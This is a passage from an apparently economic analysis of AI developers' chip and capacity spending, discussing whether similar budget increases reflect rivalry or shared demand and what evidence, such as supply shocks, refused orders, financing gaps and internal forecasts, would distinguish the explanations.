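The almost identical increases suggest a common cause, because Amazon's budget should have grown faster than the others' if it had been leading while they retreated, and the increases should have differed if the companies had been taking turns, as chemical companies did. The cause could be rising demand or the price of equipment, since memory became much more expensive in early 2026. A company that spends 10% more on chips that cost 10% more has not built anything extra. Equal increases could also result from each company matching the others.

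Another reason spending plans are a poor measure of capacity is that two firms with the same budget can end the year with very different amounts of computing power to sell. Kuehn and Chawla argue that what matters is how quickly companies turn their commitments into working computing power, which depends on electricity, land and network connections as well as chips.

### Data that would separate the explanations

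To distinguish a rival's response from shared growth in demand, researchers need an event that changes only one developer's stock, such as a local government refusing a permit or a grid connection arriving a year late. In the running example, if A's capacity unexpectedly fell from 9 units to 7.5, a rival that had been retreating would raise its sales from 4.5 to 5.25. A rival that had been matching A would cut its plans, and one that never believed in A's commitment would not react. Researchers would have to compare the rival's plans just before and just after many such events, because any single change could be a coincidence.

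If A's stock works by leaving B short, as the shortage view holds, B should grow only if it can get the particular chips or power that A has lost. Records of orders that suppliers refused or delayed would be direct evidence of a shortage. Rental prices would also help, since a rival that was short should take the freed capacity even at a high price, while one that chose to hold back has no reason to.

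To test the role of cheap finance, researchers could follow the casino study and compare competitors that face the same threat but have different amounts of debt. If only developers with rich backers or low debt respond to a rival's large order, the others may be retreating because they lack the money. Nvidia's recent pullback from financing small cloud companies could allow such a comparison, because it reduced some firms' access to credit more than others'.

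Internal forecasts would be more revealing than any of these. DuPont's team estimated how many tons of capacity its rivals would build under each plan. A developer that buys chips to make rivals scale back ought to have a similar estimate in its planning documents, while one that buys for its own use would need only a forecast of its customers' demand. Ghemawat could study DuPont's estimates because a legal case had made them public, but no comparable documents are public for an AI developer.

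Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model is a small test of how rivals respond to restraint, since the company says it delayed because of security and alignment, not a lack of customers. OpenAI and Google could treat the delay as an opportunity and speed up, or match it by slowing down too.
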